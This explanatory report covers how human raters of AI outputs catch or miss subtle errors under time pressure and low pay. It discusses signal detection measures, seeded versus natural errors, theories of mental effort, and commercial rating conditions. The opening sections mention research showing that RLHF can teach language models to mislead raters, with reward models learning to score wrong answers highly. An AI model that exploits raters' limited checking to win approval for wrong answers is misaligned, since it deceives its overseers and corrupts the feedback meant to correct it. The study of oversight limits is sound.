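# How time pressure and limited checking affect raters' detection of subtle errors

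## What raters do and how their error detection is measured

Companies that build AI systems pay raters to judge what those systems write. A rater may be a crowdworker, a contractor, a subject expert or a teacher. Developers use the ratings to compare models and to train new ones. Both uses depend on raters noticing when an answer is wrong, but an answer that takes a minute to read may take an hour to disprove, and few raters have that much time. Essay graders, radiologists, peer reviewers and software inspectors faced the same difficulty long before chatbots existed, and most of the tools for measuring it come from psychology.

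### The task from the rater's side

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each rater sees a question about a long passage, the passage itself, two possible answers, and a model's output, which gives one of the answers and an argument for it. The rater has three minutes to decide which answer is correct, and earns $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, so guessing every time would average $2.25. The passages run to about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which is too long to read carefully in three minutes, so the rater can either search for the relevant lines or rely on the model's argument.

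In the programming version of the task, the rater gets a problem and a program that a model wrote, and has ten minutes to judge the program. The rater may write test cases and run the program. Pay depends on confidence as well as correctness. With full confidence, a right verdict earns $9 and a wrong one earns $1, while a rater who stays undecided earns $2.

Raters' time and tools vary between tasks. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type their own prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. Wen and colleagues note that such feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that contractors at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique of one piece of code. They could run the code, consult manuals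 or decline the job. The instructions, questions, tools, time and pay make up the rating protocol, and a figure for how often raters catch errors means little without it.

Developers use ratings to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They sample several outputs from the model and have raters score them. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, because having people rate every output during training would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, what a rater with limited time thinks of it, and what the reward model predicts. Training directly optimizes only the predicted score. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will learn to score it highly.

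### Checking an answer and judging how it looks

Verification is work that could reveal whether a claim is true, such as finding the relevant lines in the passage, redoing a step of algebra or running the program. Surface features, such as length, fluency, layout and a confident tone, are what a rater can see without verifying anything. They can lead a rater to the same judgment as verification, since a careless answer is often badly written too, but they can mislead when the quality of the writing doesn't match the accuracy of the answer.

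An error is subtle when the answer still looks correct on a normal reading. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path starts with those characters. The code reads well and works on the obvious inputs, but it would also let through a file in a folder named "/safedir2". To catch the error, a rater has to think of that case or already know that this way of checking paths is unsafe. By contrast, one output in Wen and colleagues' reading task began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Raters could spot that contradiction without going back to the passage.

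How subtle an error is therefore depends on the reader as well as the answer. A security engineer may find the path error obvious, and a rater will find more errors hard to spot in thirty seconds than in thirty minutes.

### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. The rater flags each answer as wrong or approves it as correct.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
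|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The wrong-approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, 8 of 20, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the rater flags, 8 of 80, or 10%.

Anyone who plans to use the approved answers will care about the share of them that is wrong. The rater approved 80 answers, 8 of which are wrong, so the share is 10%. (It equals the false-alarm rate only because the rater in this example flags exactly as many answers as are wrong.) This share depends on the quality of the batch as well as on the rater. If 50 of the 100 answers had been wrong, a rater with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have approved 20 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so 31% of the approved answers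 would have been wrong.

Researchers use "false positive" in opposite senses. For Wen and colleagues, a positive is an approval, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the rater accepted. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, a positive is a flag, and a false positive is a complaint about something that was fine. The denominator differs as well. The benchmark divides false flags by all the flags a system raised on unaltered papers, so the rate can rise even when the number of false flags falls. When the testers gave one model, GPT-5.5, a more structured prompt for machine-learning papers, its false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its false-positive rate rose from about 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69.

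The term "false-positive rate" is ambiguous. For the rater in the table, it is 10% if it means the share of right answers flagged, 40% if it means the share of wrong answers approved, and coincidentally also 40% if it means the share of flags that were mistaken. The plainer names above avoid this ambiguity.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A detection rate depends on both how well a rater can tell wrong answers from right ones and how readily the rater flags answers. A rater who flagged all 100 answers would catch every error without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee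 AI systems and must notice inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that every answer leaves the rater with some amount of suspicion. Wrong answers raise more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some right answers seem fishy, and some wrong ones seem fine. The rater flags an answer when suspicion passes a certain level, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and the average for right answers, in standard deviations. With H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

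d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. For the rater in the example, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282. So d' is about 1.535 and the criterion c about 0.51. A d' of zero would mean that the rater could not tell wrong answers from right ones at all. A c of zero would mean no leaning either way, and a positive c means a reluctance to flag, which this rater has.

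It helps to hold d' at 1.535 and move only the criterion. The formulas then give the following for the same 100 answers.

| Criterion (c) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Verdicts correct | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 7% |
| 0.51 | 60% | 10% | 84% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 41% | 4% | 85% | 13% |

The rater's ability to tell good answers from bad is the same in every row, but detection falls from 78% to 41% as the rater becomes more reluctant to flag answers. The share of correct verdicts rises, because most of the answers are right and a reluctant rater seldom flags a right one. A rater who approved all 100 answers without reading them would score 80%, which is better than the top row. Percent correct is therefore a poor measure of error detection when most answers are right, which is also when raters tend to become more reluctant to flag.

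Stanislaw and Todorov report that L. H. Garland told American radiologists in 1949 that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement seemed disturbing and mysterious until researchers traced part of it to radiologists' use of different criteria. When raters detect fewer errors, the remedy depends on the cause. If they have grown reluctant to flag errors, new instructions or a new bonus may restore detection. But if they can no longer tell wrong from right, encouraging them to flag more will mostly produce false alarms.

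A researcher must show raters both right and wrong answers to compute d'. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake", and it also occurs in work on AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false positives, so the gap may reflect better judgement, a lower threshold for flagging problems, or both.

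The measure d' is independent of the criterion only if raters' suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both right and wrong answers. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as the more doubtful assumption, which can be tested with graded confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. There is good reason to doubt it for AI answers, since wrong answers probably range from absurd to nearly perfect while right answers vary less. A d' from a rating study is best read as an estimate that allows fairer comparisons than a raw detection rate does.

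Tasks in which the rater picks the better of two answers do not involve a criterion. Wixted notes that percent correct is then a good measure, because the rater chooses whichever item gives the stronger signal. The rater in the example should choose correctly about 86% of the time when shown one right and one wrong answer side by side. But real pairs do not always contain one of each, and if both answers are wrong, the rater's preference does not show whether they noticed the errors.

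### How researchers know which answers are wrong

Every rate above depends on gold labels, the verdicts that researchers treat as true when scoring raters. Researchers get these labels by planting errors, having stronger reviewers find existing errors, or using tasks that come with an answer key, and each method biases the measured rates.

Planting errors, or seeding, gives the most certainty that an error exists. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one as if they had just caught it in review. The contractors also had access to an AI critic and were asked to confirm that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. The resulting bugs were harder for people to spot than natural ones and more severe on average. McAleese and colleagues accept that the planted bugs differ from the errors a model makes unprompted, so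 a detection rate on them measures how well raters find deliberately hidden bugs and may understate what raters catch in ordinary work.

Seeding can also mislead in the other direction if the planted errors are crude. The results also depend on what kinds of error the planter thinks of. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were places where he had deleted information from a paper, so a test without deletions would have made every system look better. An answer with one seeded error may also contain others that nobody planted. A rater who flags one of those is right, but a scorer who has only the list of planted errors will count it as a false alarm. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* dealt with this by sending flags on its unaltered papers to a panel, which could rule a flag ambiguous as well as false.

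Natural errors are the ones that matter in practice, but they can only be counted once someone has found them. McAleese and colleagues also assembled a set of natural bugs from cases where an earlier rater had given the code a low score and pointed to a clear problem. These bugs were typically easier to spot because a person had already spotted them. The set excludes the errors that the first rater missed, which are the subtle ones, so a detection rate measured on such a set will overstate how well raters detect errors.

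The number of natural errors found also depends on how thoroughly raters check. McAleese and colleagues re-examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". A second rater working alone gave 6% of such answers a poor rating. With an AI critique, raters found a serious problem in 24%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already claimed to find a problem. Still, a researcher who treated the first rater's "flawless" labels as ground truth would have counted many correctly detected errors as false alarms.

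Some studies use both planted and natural mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Separately, human researchers examined the 316 problems it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). These percentages cannot be combined into a d' because the 60% is for planted mistakes and the 83% is for natural ones, and neither is a false-alarm rate.

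Researchers with an answer key can score raters automatically. Wen and colleagues took their reading questions from a dataset called QuALITY, where three to five people had settled each correct answer with no time limit, and their programming problems from APPS, where each problem has about 34 tests on average. People still have to create such a key, but they do it beforehand and without time pressure. Using a key also restricts research to questions with a settled answer, which leaves out much of what people ask chatbots. Tests can also miss errors. If a program passes every test but fails on a case they don't cover, a rater who spots the flaw is marked wrong and loses the accuracy bonus.

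Answer keys usually cover only the final answer, so in the reading task, an output that picks the correct option but defends it with an invented quotation counts as correct. Marking the faulty step would be more informative, but experts struggle to agree on which step that is. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions with expert notes on where each goes wrong, reports that the location of an error can stay ambiguous even when both the correct and the flawed answer are known. Most studies instead use a single verdict on the whole answer, so a rater who flags a wrong answer for a bad reason gets full credit.

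## Why people stop checking: theories of mental effort

After reading an answer, a rater must decide whether to look anything up, and then whether to look up anything else. Psychologists and economists explain this decision in several ways. They agree that mental effort has a downside, but disagree about whether people who avoid it are making a mistake. This disagreement matters to anyone who runs a rating project because it affects whether better pay would help.

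### Misers and satisficers

The psychologist Shelley Taylor called people "cognitive misers" in 1981, and the phrase spread through *Social Cognition*, the 1984 textbook she wrote with Susan Fiske. It means that people have a limited capacity to process information and take shortcuts wherever they can. The idea summed up many findings on stereotypes and snap judgements and was not based on a single experiment. It predicts that a rater will go by whatever is easiest to see, such as a confident tone or a neat layout, but not when a rater will make an effort, as people sometimes do. Fiske and Taylor later preferred the term "motivated tactician", for someone who switches between quick and careful thinking depending on what is at stake.

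According to the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, answering a survey question well means understanding it, searching memory, forming a judgement and fitting that judgement to the options offered. Some people do all of this carelessly, and some skip the searching and judging. Krosnick called both satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough. He expected people to satisfice more when a question is hard, and less when they are able and motivated.

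Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, examined the idea with data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. The better-known evidence comes from the 1984 survey, in which some respondents saw a list of desirable qualities in a child and others saw the same list reversed. Respondents chose a quality more often when it was near the top of the list, and the effect was stronger among those with less schooling and a smaller vocabulary.

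A rater who satisfices mildly might approve an answer after finding one thing to like in it, while one who satisfices completely might give every answer four out of five. A project manager can spot the row of fours, but mild satisficing looks like ordinary work.

### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Keith Stanovich and Richard West named them System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman popularized the names in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In Kahneman's version, an answer comes to mind at once, and slow thinking may or may not correct it.

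The best-known test is Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005), which has three questions. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Adding the two prices is enough to catch the mistake, yet a third of Frederick's 3,428 respondents, many of them university students, got all three questions wrong. Those who missed the bat-and-ball question also thought it was easier, guessing that 92% of people would solve it, while those who had solved it guessed 62%.

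Kahneman and Frederick explained such errors by attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. A rater asked whether an answer is correct may instead judge whether it sounds like an expert wrote it. That rater would honestly report having judged correctness, whereas a rater who satisfices may know that they skipped some of the checking. Stanovich also distinguishes the ability to reason carefully from the inclination to start. If he is right, hiring cleverer raters will help less than one might hope.

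Critics doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the features assigned to each kind do not reliably occur together. A proofreader spots a typo quickly and without effort, but also on purpose. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements follow the same kinds of rules, so a single system could explain both.

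Jonathan Evans and Stanovich replied in 2013 that speed and effort are typical features of the two types of thinking but do not define them. They defined slow thinking as thinking that draws on working memory, the small store people use to hold things in mind. They also preferred "types" to "systems", because "systems" had suggested two separate parts of the brain. Their reply answers the objection but makes the theory harder to disprove, since a quick deliberate judgement no longer counts against it.

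Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people answer bat-and-ball questions against a deadline while remembering a pattern, and then let them think again. Most people who finished with the right answer had given it at the first attempt, so they had not reached it by slowly correcting a wrong answer. De Neys and others now suggest that fast thinking can produce several answers at once, and that a conflict between them prompts a person to slow down.

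This version fits rating work fairly well. A security engineer who reads the "/safedir" code feels that something is off and looks closer, while another rater feels no conflict, so nothing prompts them to check.

### Experiments on avoiding effort

All of these theories assume that people dislike mental effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, pointed out that nobody had tested this directly. They had 43 people choose cards from two decks 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, people said whether it was below five, and if purple, whether it was even. The colour usually stayed the same from card to card in one deck, but changed nine times in ten in the other, so people had to keep switching tasks. Nobody told them about the difference, but they chose the easier deck 68% of the time.

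Participants were not choosing the easy deck to leave early, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. Nor does avoiding mistakes explain the choice, since 14 people made more errors on the easy deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Another 12 said they had never noticed a difference between the decks, yet they chose the easy one 71% of the time. A rater could likewise drift towards less demanding ways of judging without deciding to.

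The finding holds for the kind of people who do online rating work. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* (Patzelt, Kool and colleagues, 2019), 811 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, did a similar task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. Workers with higher IQ scores avoided effort slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). Kool and colleagues had found that people who were better at the task itself avoided effort less, so it is unclear whether more able raters would be more willing to make an effort.

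How strongly people prefer the easier of two tasks depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 46 of 50 participants favoured following a colour cue over a harder task that involved judging quantities. But *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports that people were fairly indifferent between two tasks of similar difficulty, and that some preferred the harder one. Looking up a claim is considerably harder than skimming an answer, so most raters would probably prefer to skim.

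Choosing a deck differs from skipping a check, however, because Kool's participants answered about 98% of cards correctly whichever deck they used. The experiment shows that people avoid effort, but not how much accuracy they would give up to avoid it. This aversion can also be weak. In a later experiment by the same team, paying people one cent for each game they finished reduced the avoidance as much as paying ten. Kool and Botvinick (2014) conclude from such work that people sustain mental effort only when they have a reason to.

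### Thinking as a budget

If effort is a cost, people can spend too much of it as well as too little. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask which way of thinking would serve a person best given limited time and a limited brain. Their answer is the one that maximizes

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

A person who spends a minute thinking gives up whatever else they could have done with it. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and experience have already given people shortcuts that come close to the best trade-off between good decisions and time, so they don't assume people work it out each time. In one line of research they describe, people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off.

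Satisficing can be one of these shortcuts. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles. If the second pays at least $5.50 whatever happens, they have little reason to study the remaining five. Stopping there is the best policy if looking further takes enough effort.

Checking information can take effort even when the information is free. The economist Christopher Sims made this the basis of his theory of rational inattention (2003), in which people have limited attention and use it where it is most valuable. As Lieder and Griffiths explain, this could be why shoppers do not cut back as their bank balance falls, though they could check it at any time. A rater who can open the source document with one click faces the same limit on attention. In a related model by the economist Xavier Gabaix, people attend to the few things that matter most and assume default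 values for the rest. A rater who did this would check the two most striking claims in a long answer and assume the others were correct, missing an error in a dull sentence.

How well a shortcut works also depends on where people learned it. Most raters learned to trust clear writing by reading human authors, and this habit may mislead them when they read a language model's output.

### When is one more check worth it?

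The same reasoning gives a rule for a single check. Let p be the chance that the next claim is wrong and h the chance that checking would show it. Let B be what catching the error is worth to the rater, w the value of a minute of the rater's time, and t the minutes the check takes. The rater gains B only if the claim is wrong and the check shows it, so the check is worth p × h × B on average. It costs w × t whatever it shows. The rater should therefore check only if

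p × h × B > w × t

Suppose a rater is deciding whether to check a claim that has a 5% chance of being wrong. The check takes a minute and a half and would catch an error 80% of the time. Catching the error is worth 50 cents to the rater, whose time is worth 25 cents a minute ($15 an hour). The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × $0.50, or 2 cents, but the time costs 37.5 cents. The table gives the value each number would need for the check to break even, with the others unchanged.

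| What changes | In the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Value of catching the error (B) | $0.50 | about $9.40 |
| Chance that the claim is wrong (p) | 5% | about 94% |
| Time the check takes (t) | 90 seconds | about 5 seconds |
| Value of the rater's time (w) | $15 an hour | $0.80 an hour |

A rater in this position should do only the checks that take less than about five seconds, which leaves little besides looking at the answer again. If a whole answer contains ten such claims, each right or wrong independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. Even so, the rater does better by approving the answer unchecked, because checking all ten claims would take $3.75 worth of time for a one-in-three chance of earning 50 cents.

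Other protocols give raters more reason to check. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters earned $1.50 more for a right decision than for a wrong one. Under the same assumptions about time and h, a 90-second search of the passage would be financially worthwhile once the rater thought the model's answer was more than 31% likely to be wrong.

The rule is a simplification. It accounts only for the next check, so it undervalues work that makes later checks easier, such as finding the right section of a long document. B has to include everything the rater gets from catching an error: a bonus, a lower risk of dismissal, the satisfaction of doing the job properly. In jobs where nobody ever finds out whether a verdict was right, that satisfaction may make up most of B. And p is the rater's own estimate, which may be far from the true value.

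### Is skipping a check a mistake?

By this rule, the rater in the example reasons correctly in skipping the check, though the developer might want it done. If catching the error is worth $20 to the developer, the check is worth 80 cents to the developer and uses 37.5 cents of the rater's time. The check should happen, but it won't, because the rater gets only 50 cents of the $20.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their effort to what they gain from it. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, participants choosing a film made little effort when every option was attractive and more when finding a good one mattered, which the paper calls "a reasonable adaptation". People can also think too much, which a cognitive miser would not do. Lieder and Griffiths cite research on simple visual judgements, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, in which people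 gathered more evidence than the amount that would have earned them the most.

Skipping the check on the bat-and-ball question is harder to explain as a sensible use of effort. The check takes a couple of seconds, so at $15 an hour it costs about a cent. But people who answer 10 cents are usually confident, and if they see almost no chance of being wrong, even a one-cent check seems wasteful. They may be weighing costs and benefits sensibly but badly underestimating p, the chance of an error. A fluent answer could lead a rater to make the same mistake. Better pay would raise B for such a rater, but it would help little if the rater's estimate of p were close to zero. Showing raters the errors they have missed might help more.

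Resource-rational accounts have a weakness too, because almost any behaviour looks optimal if the theorist can decide afterwards how heavily to weigh the time and effort of thinking. In Lieder and Griffiths' method, researchers revise their assumptions about this weighting when a prediction fails. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a tool for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

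Skipping a check seems sensible when the check takes a minute or more and the rater earns ordinary pay, and calling it laziness misplaces the blame. The case for calling it a defect is much stronger when the check takes a few seconds.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings developers use for RLHF do not record a preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people who answered the same policy question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and gave one because they were asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

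Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had rated two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%). In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 were (36%). The PluriHarms figure overstates unreliability, because in more than half of those pairs one request really was more harmful than the other. Among pairs that differed only in wording, 29% had ratings more than 15 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

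The team also examined 44 PRISM cases in which a rater gave the same response two scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In 14 cases, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, including one where a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 one time and 1 another.

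The 57% comes from 44 cases that the team selected for being inconsistent. The team also judged whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each one. The figure therefore doesn't estimate the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing raters, but its analysis reports a gap between two groups.) Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The scale may account for part of the gap, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

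Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. This is good evidence against blaming a few bad raters, but weaker evidence against satisficing, because a person can pass an attention check and then skim the next item.

Most of these ratings concern values, where there may be no error to miss. But the same instability appeared in ratings of factual claims, which are true or false regardless of the rater's views. One person scored the same correct explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. A low score from a rater this inconsistent is weak evidence that they found a mistake.

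## Pay, quotas and the time raters are given

Developers and the firms that supply their raters decide how long a rating may take and what it pays, so they largely determine whether checking is worthwhile for the rater. Few papers on AI evaluation report how long each rating took, and the reported times vary widely.

### How long a rating takes

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) records 4,200 judgements by 32 professional data annotators. Each item was a chatbot conversation of three to five turns with two replies. The annotator chose the more helpful reply or, in half the items, the more harmless one, and could also call a tie. Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud, which took several times as long as choosing had.

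| What the rater did | Time per item | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the more helpful of two replies | 47 seconds (median) | Logged by He and colleagues |
| Chose the more harmless of two replies | 48 seconds (median) | Logged by He and colleagues |
| Voted on Chatbot Arena | about 1 minute | Estimate given by Wen and colleagues |
| Picked the right answer to a question about a long passage | up to 3 minutes | Limit set by Wen and colleagues |
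| Explained a helpfulness choice aloud | 3.5 minutes (median) | Logged by He and colleagues |
| Explained a harmlessness choice aloud | 4.7 minutes (median) | Logged by He and colleagues |
| Judged whether a program was correct | up to 10 minutes | Limit set by Wen and colleagues |
| Wrote a critique of a piece of code | about 50 minutes (median) | Reported by McAleese and colleagues |

Writing a code critique took about sixty times as long as choosing between two replies. At $15 an hour, the choice would cost about 20 cents and the critique $12.50, so a fixed budget buys far more choices than critiques.

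Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, or fewer than 200 words in 47 seconds. An annotator who read the conversation and both replies had little time left to look anything up. The logged times may miss some checking, though, because they exclude idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, and a web search in another window could count as idle.

Fifty minutes did not guarantee a thorough review either. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study came from the pool that trains ChatGPT and had a median of five years' self-reported Python experience. They declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the task was broken or not in English. Yet they made fewer comments without AI help, and they missed many of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty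 of the bugs. More time might lengthen a review, but a contractor who doesn't know the library may still not know what to look for.

### Deadlines and pay in commercial rating

Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that some of the people rating answers from Google's Bard chatbot (later renamed Gemini) earned as little as $14 an hour. They worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture. According to internal documents, raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. They had no specific expertise in the subjects, which ranged from medication doses to state laws.

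Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as a minor error. A rater who let such an error pass may have noticed it and followed the instructions.

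Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that ratings do not directly affect its models' output. It disputed one rater's claim that an automated system flagged people for working too slowly. Google also said that its suppliers set pay, hours and tasks. Appen did not respond, and Accenture declined to discuss its clients.

Time was still a complaint two years later. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that one rater at GlobalLogic, another Google supplier, had 15 minutes per task, down from 30, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Google again said ratings were one of many sources of feedback and did not directly change its models.

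For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025, including raters and content moderators. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Of the 69% who had a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. About a third reported skipping tasks or passing them to someone else every week for this reason. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so it probably overrepresents people with complaints.

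Several workers described losing pay when they ran over. A worker at Telus, another supplier, said that a review with a five-minute target earned five minutes' pay even if it took ten. At the median wage of $15 an hour, that would cut the hourly rate to $7.50, and any checking after the fifth minute would be unpaid. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, said that tasks on some projects expired at the time limit and then paid nothing. On a one-hour task with that rule, a rater who checks one more claim in the 59th minute risks losing the whole fee.

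Raters also know less about the quality standard than about the time limit. Only 14% of respondents said the measures for staying in good standing were completely clear. If raters don't know how their ratings will be judged, it makes sense for them to focus on finishing on time.

Google's responsibility for these deadlines is disputed. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the person in charge of Google's rating projects had warned raters to get their times down or lose their jobs. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes research by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, which found that large technology companies can shape conditions at their suppliers by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines.

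### Rating outside one's expertise

GlobalLogic's raters could once skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google told the firm in December 2024 not to let raters skip such prompts. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say the new policy encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood. Google told TechCrunch that raters also give feedback on style and format. But a rater who follows the policy on a medical answer might score its clarity without being able to tell whether the dose is right.

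Some platforms now recruit experts. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors to evaluate AI answers, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). The figures come from an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale. Posada also cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 platform workers, nearly all of whom said that demands had risen while pay and time per task had fallen.

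Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, published in October 2026, describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. The project withheld pay for tasks that ran over the limit. It also tripled its workforce, and new tasks then disappeared within seconds. Her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. This is one person's account, but it shows how a shortage of tasks can add to the pressure of a deadline, because someone else may take the next task while a rater is still checking the current one.

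Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. It denies breaking the law and says the workers were independent contractors. Infobae reports that a judge had not given final approval by 17 November 2026. A separate lawsuit accuses Mercor, which supplies lawyers, doctors and engineers to AI companies, of monitoring workers' screens and deducting hours before paying them.

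### Does money buy checking?

*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), citing WIRED, reports that GlobalLogic paid its own "super raters", many of whom had advanced degrees, $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same job. Comparing the two groups' accuracy would not show how pay affects a given rater's accuracy, because higher pay may also attract better raters. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning pay at random.

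In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had 611 workers on Mechanical Turk put sets of traffic photographs in chronological order, for between nothing and ten cents a set. Workers paid more per set sorted more sets but were no more accurate. Higher pay also did not make them feel well paid. Those paid one cent a set thought five cents would be fair, and those paid ten cents thought 13 cents would be.

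In a second experiment, Mason and Watts had people look for words hidden in a grid of letters and paid them either for each word or for each completed puzzle. People found more words per puzzle when they were paid only for completed puzzles. This scheme is hard to apply to rating because nobody can easily check whether a rater has found every error in an answer, whereas a computer can check whether someone has found every word in a puzzle.

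Very large rewards can make people spend longer on a problem without making them much more accurate. Benjamin Enke and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2021), gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that often mislead people, including the Cognitive Reflection Test. Some students had no money at stake, some had an ordinary laboratory bonus, and some could win a hundred times that bonus, which was more than a month's income. The highest stakes increased response times by 40% but improved accuracy only slightly or not at all. The largest gains came on problems where people had to resist an intuitive answer.

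This suggests that a bonus could help raters catch errors they would notice on a second look. It is weaker evidence about errors that raters would have to look up, because Enke's students had only their own reasoning. Raters with a search engine might more easily use extra time to improve their accuracy.

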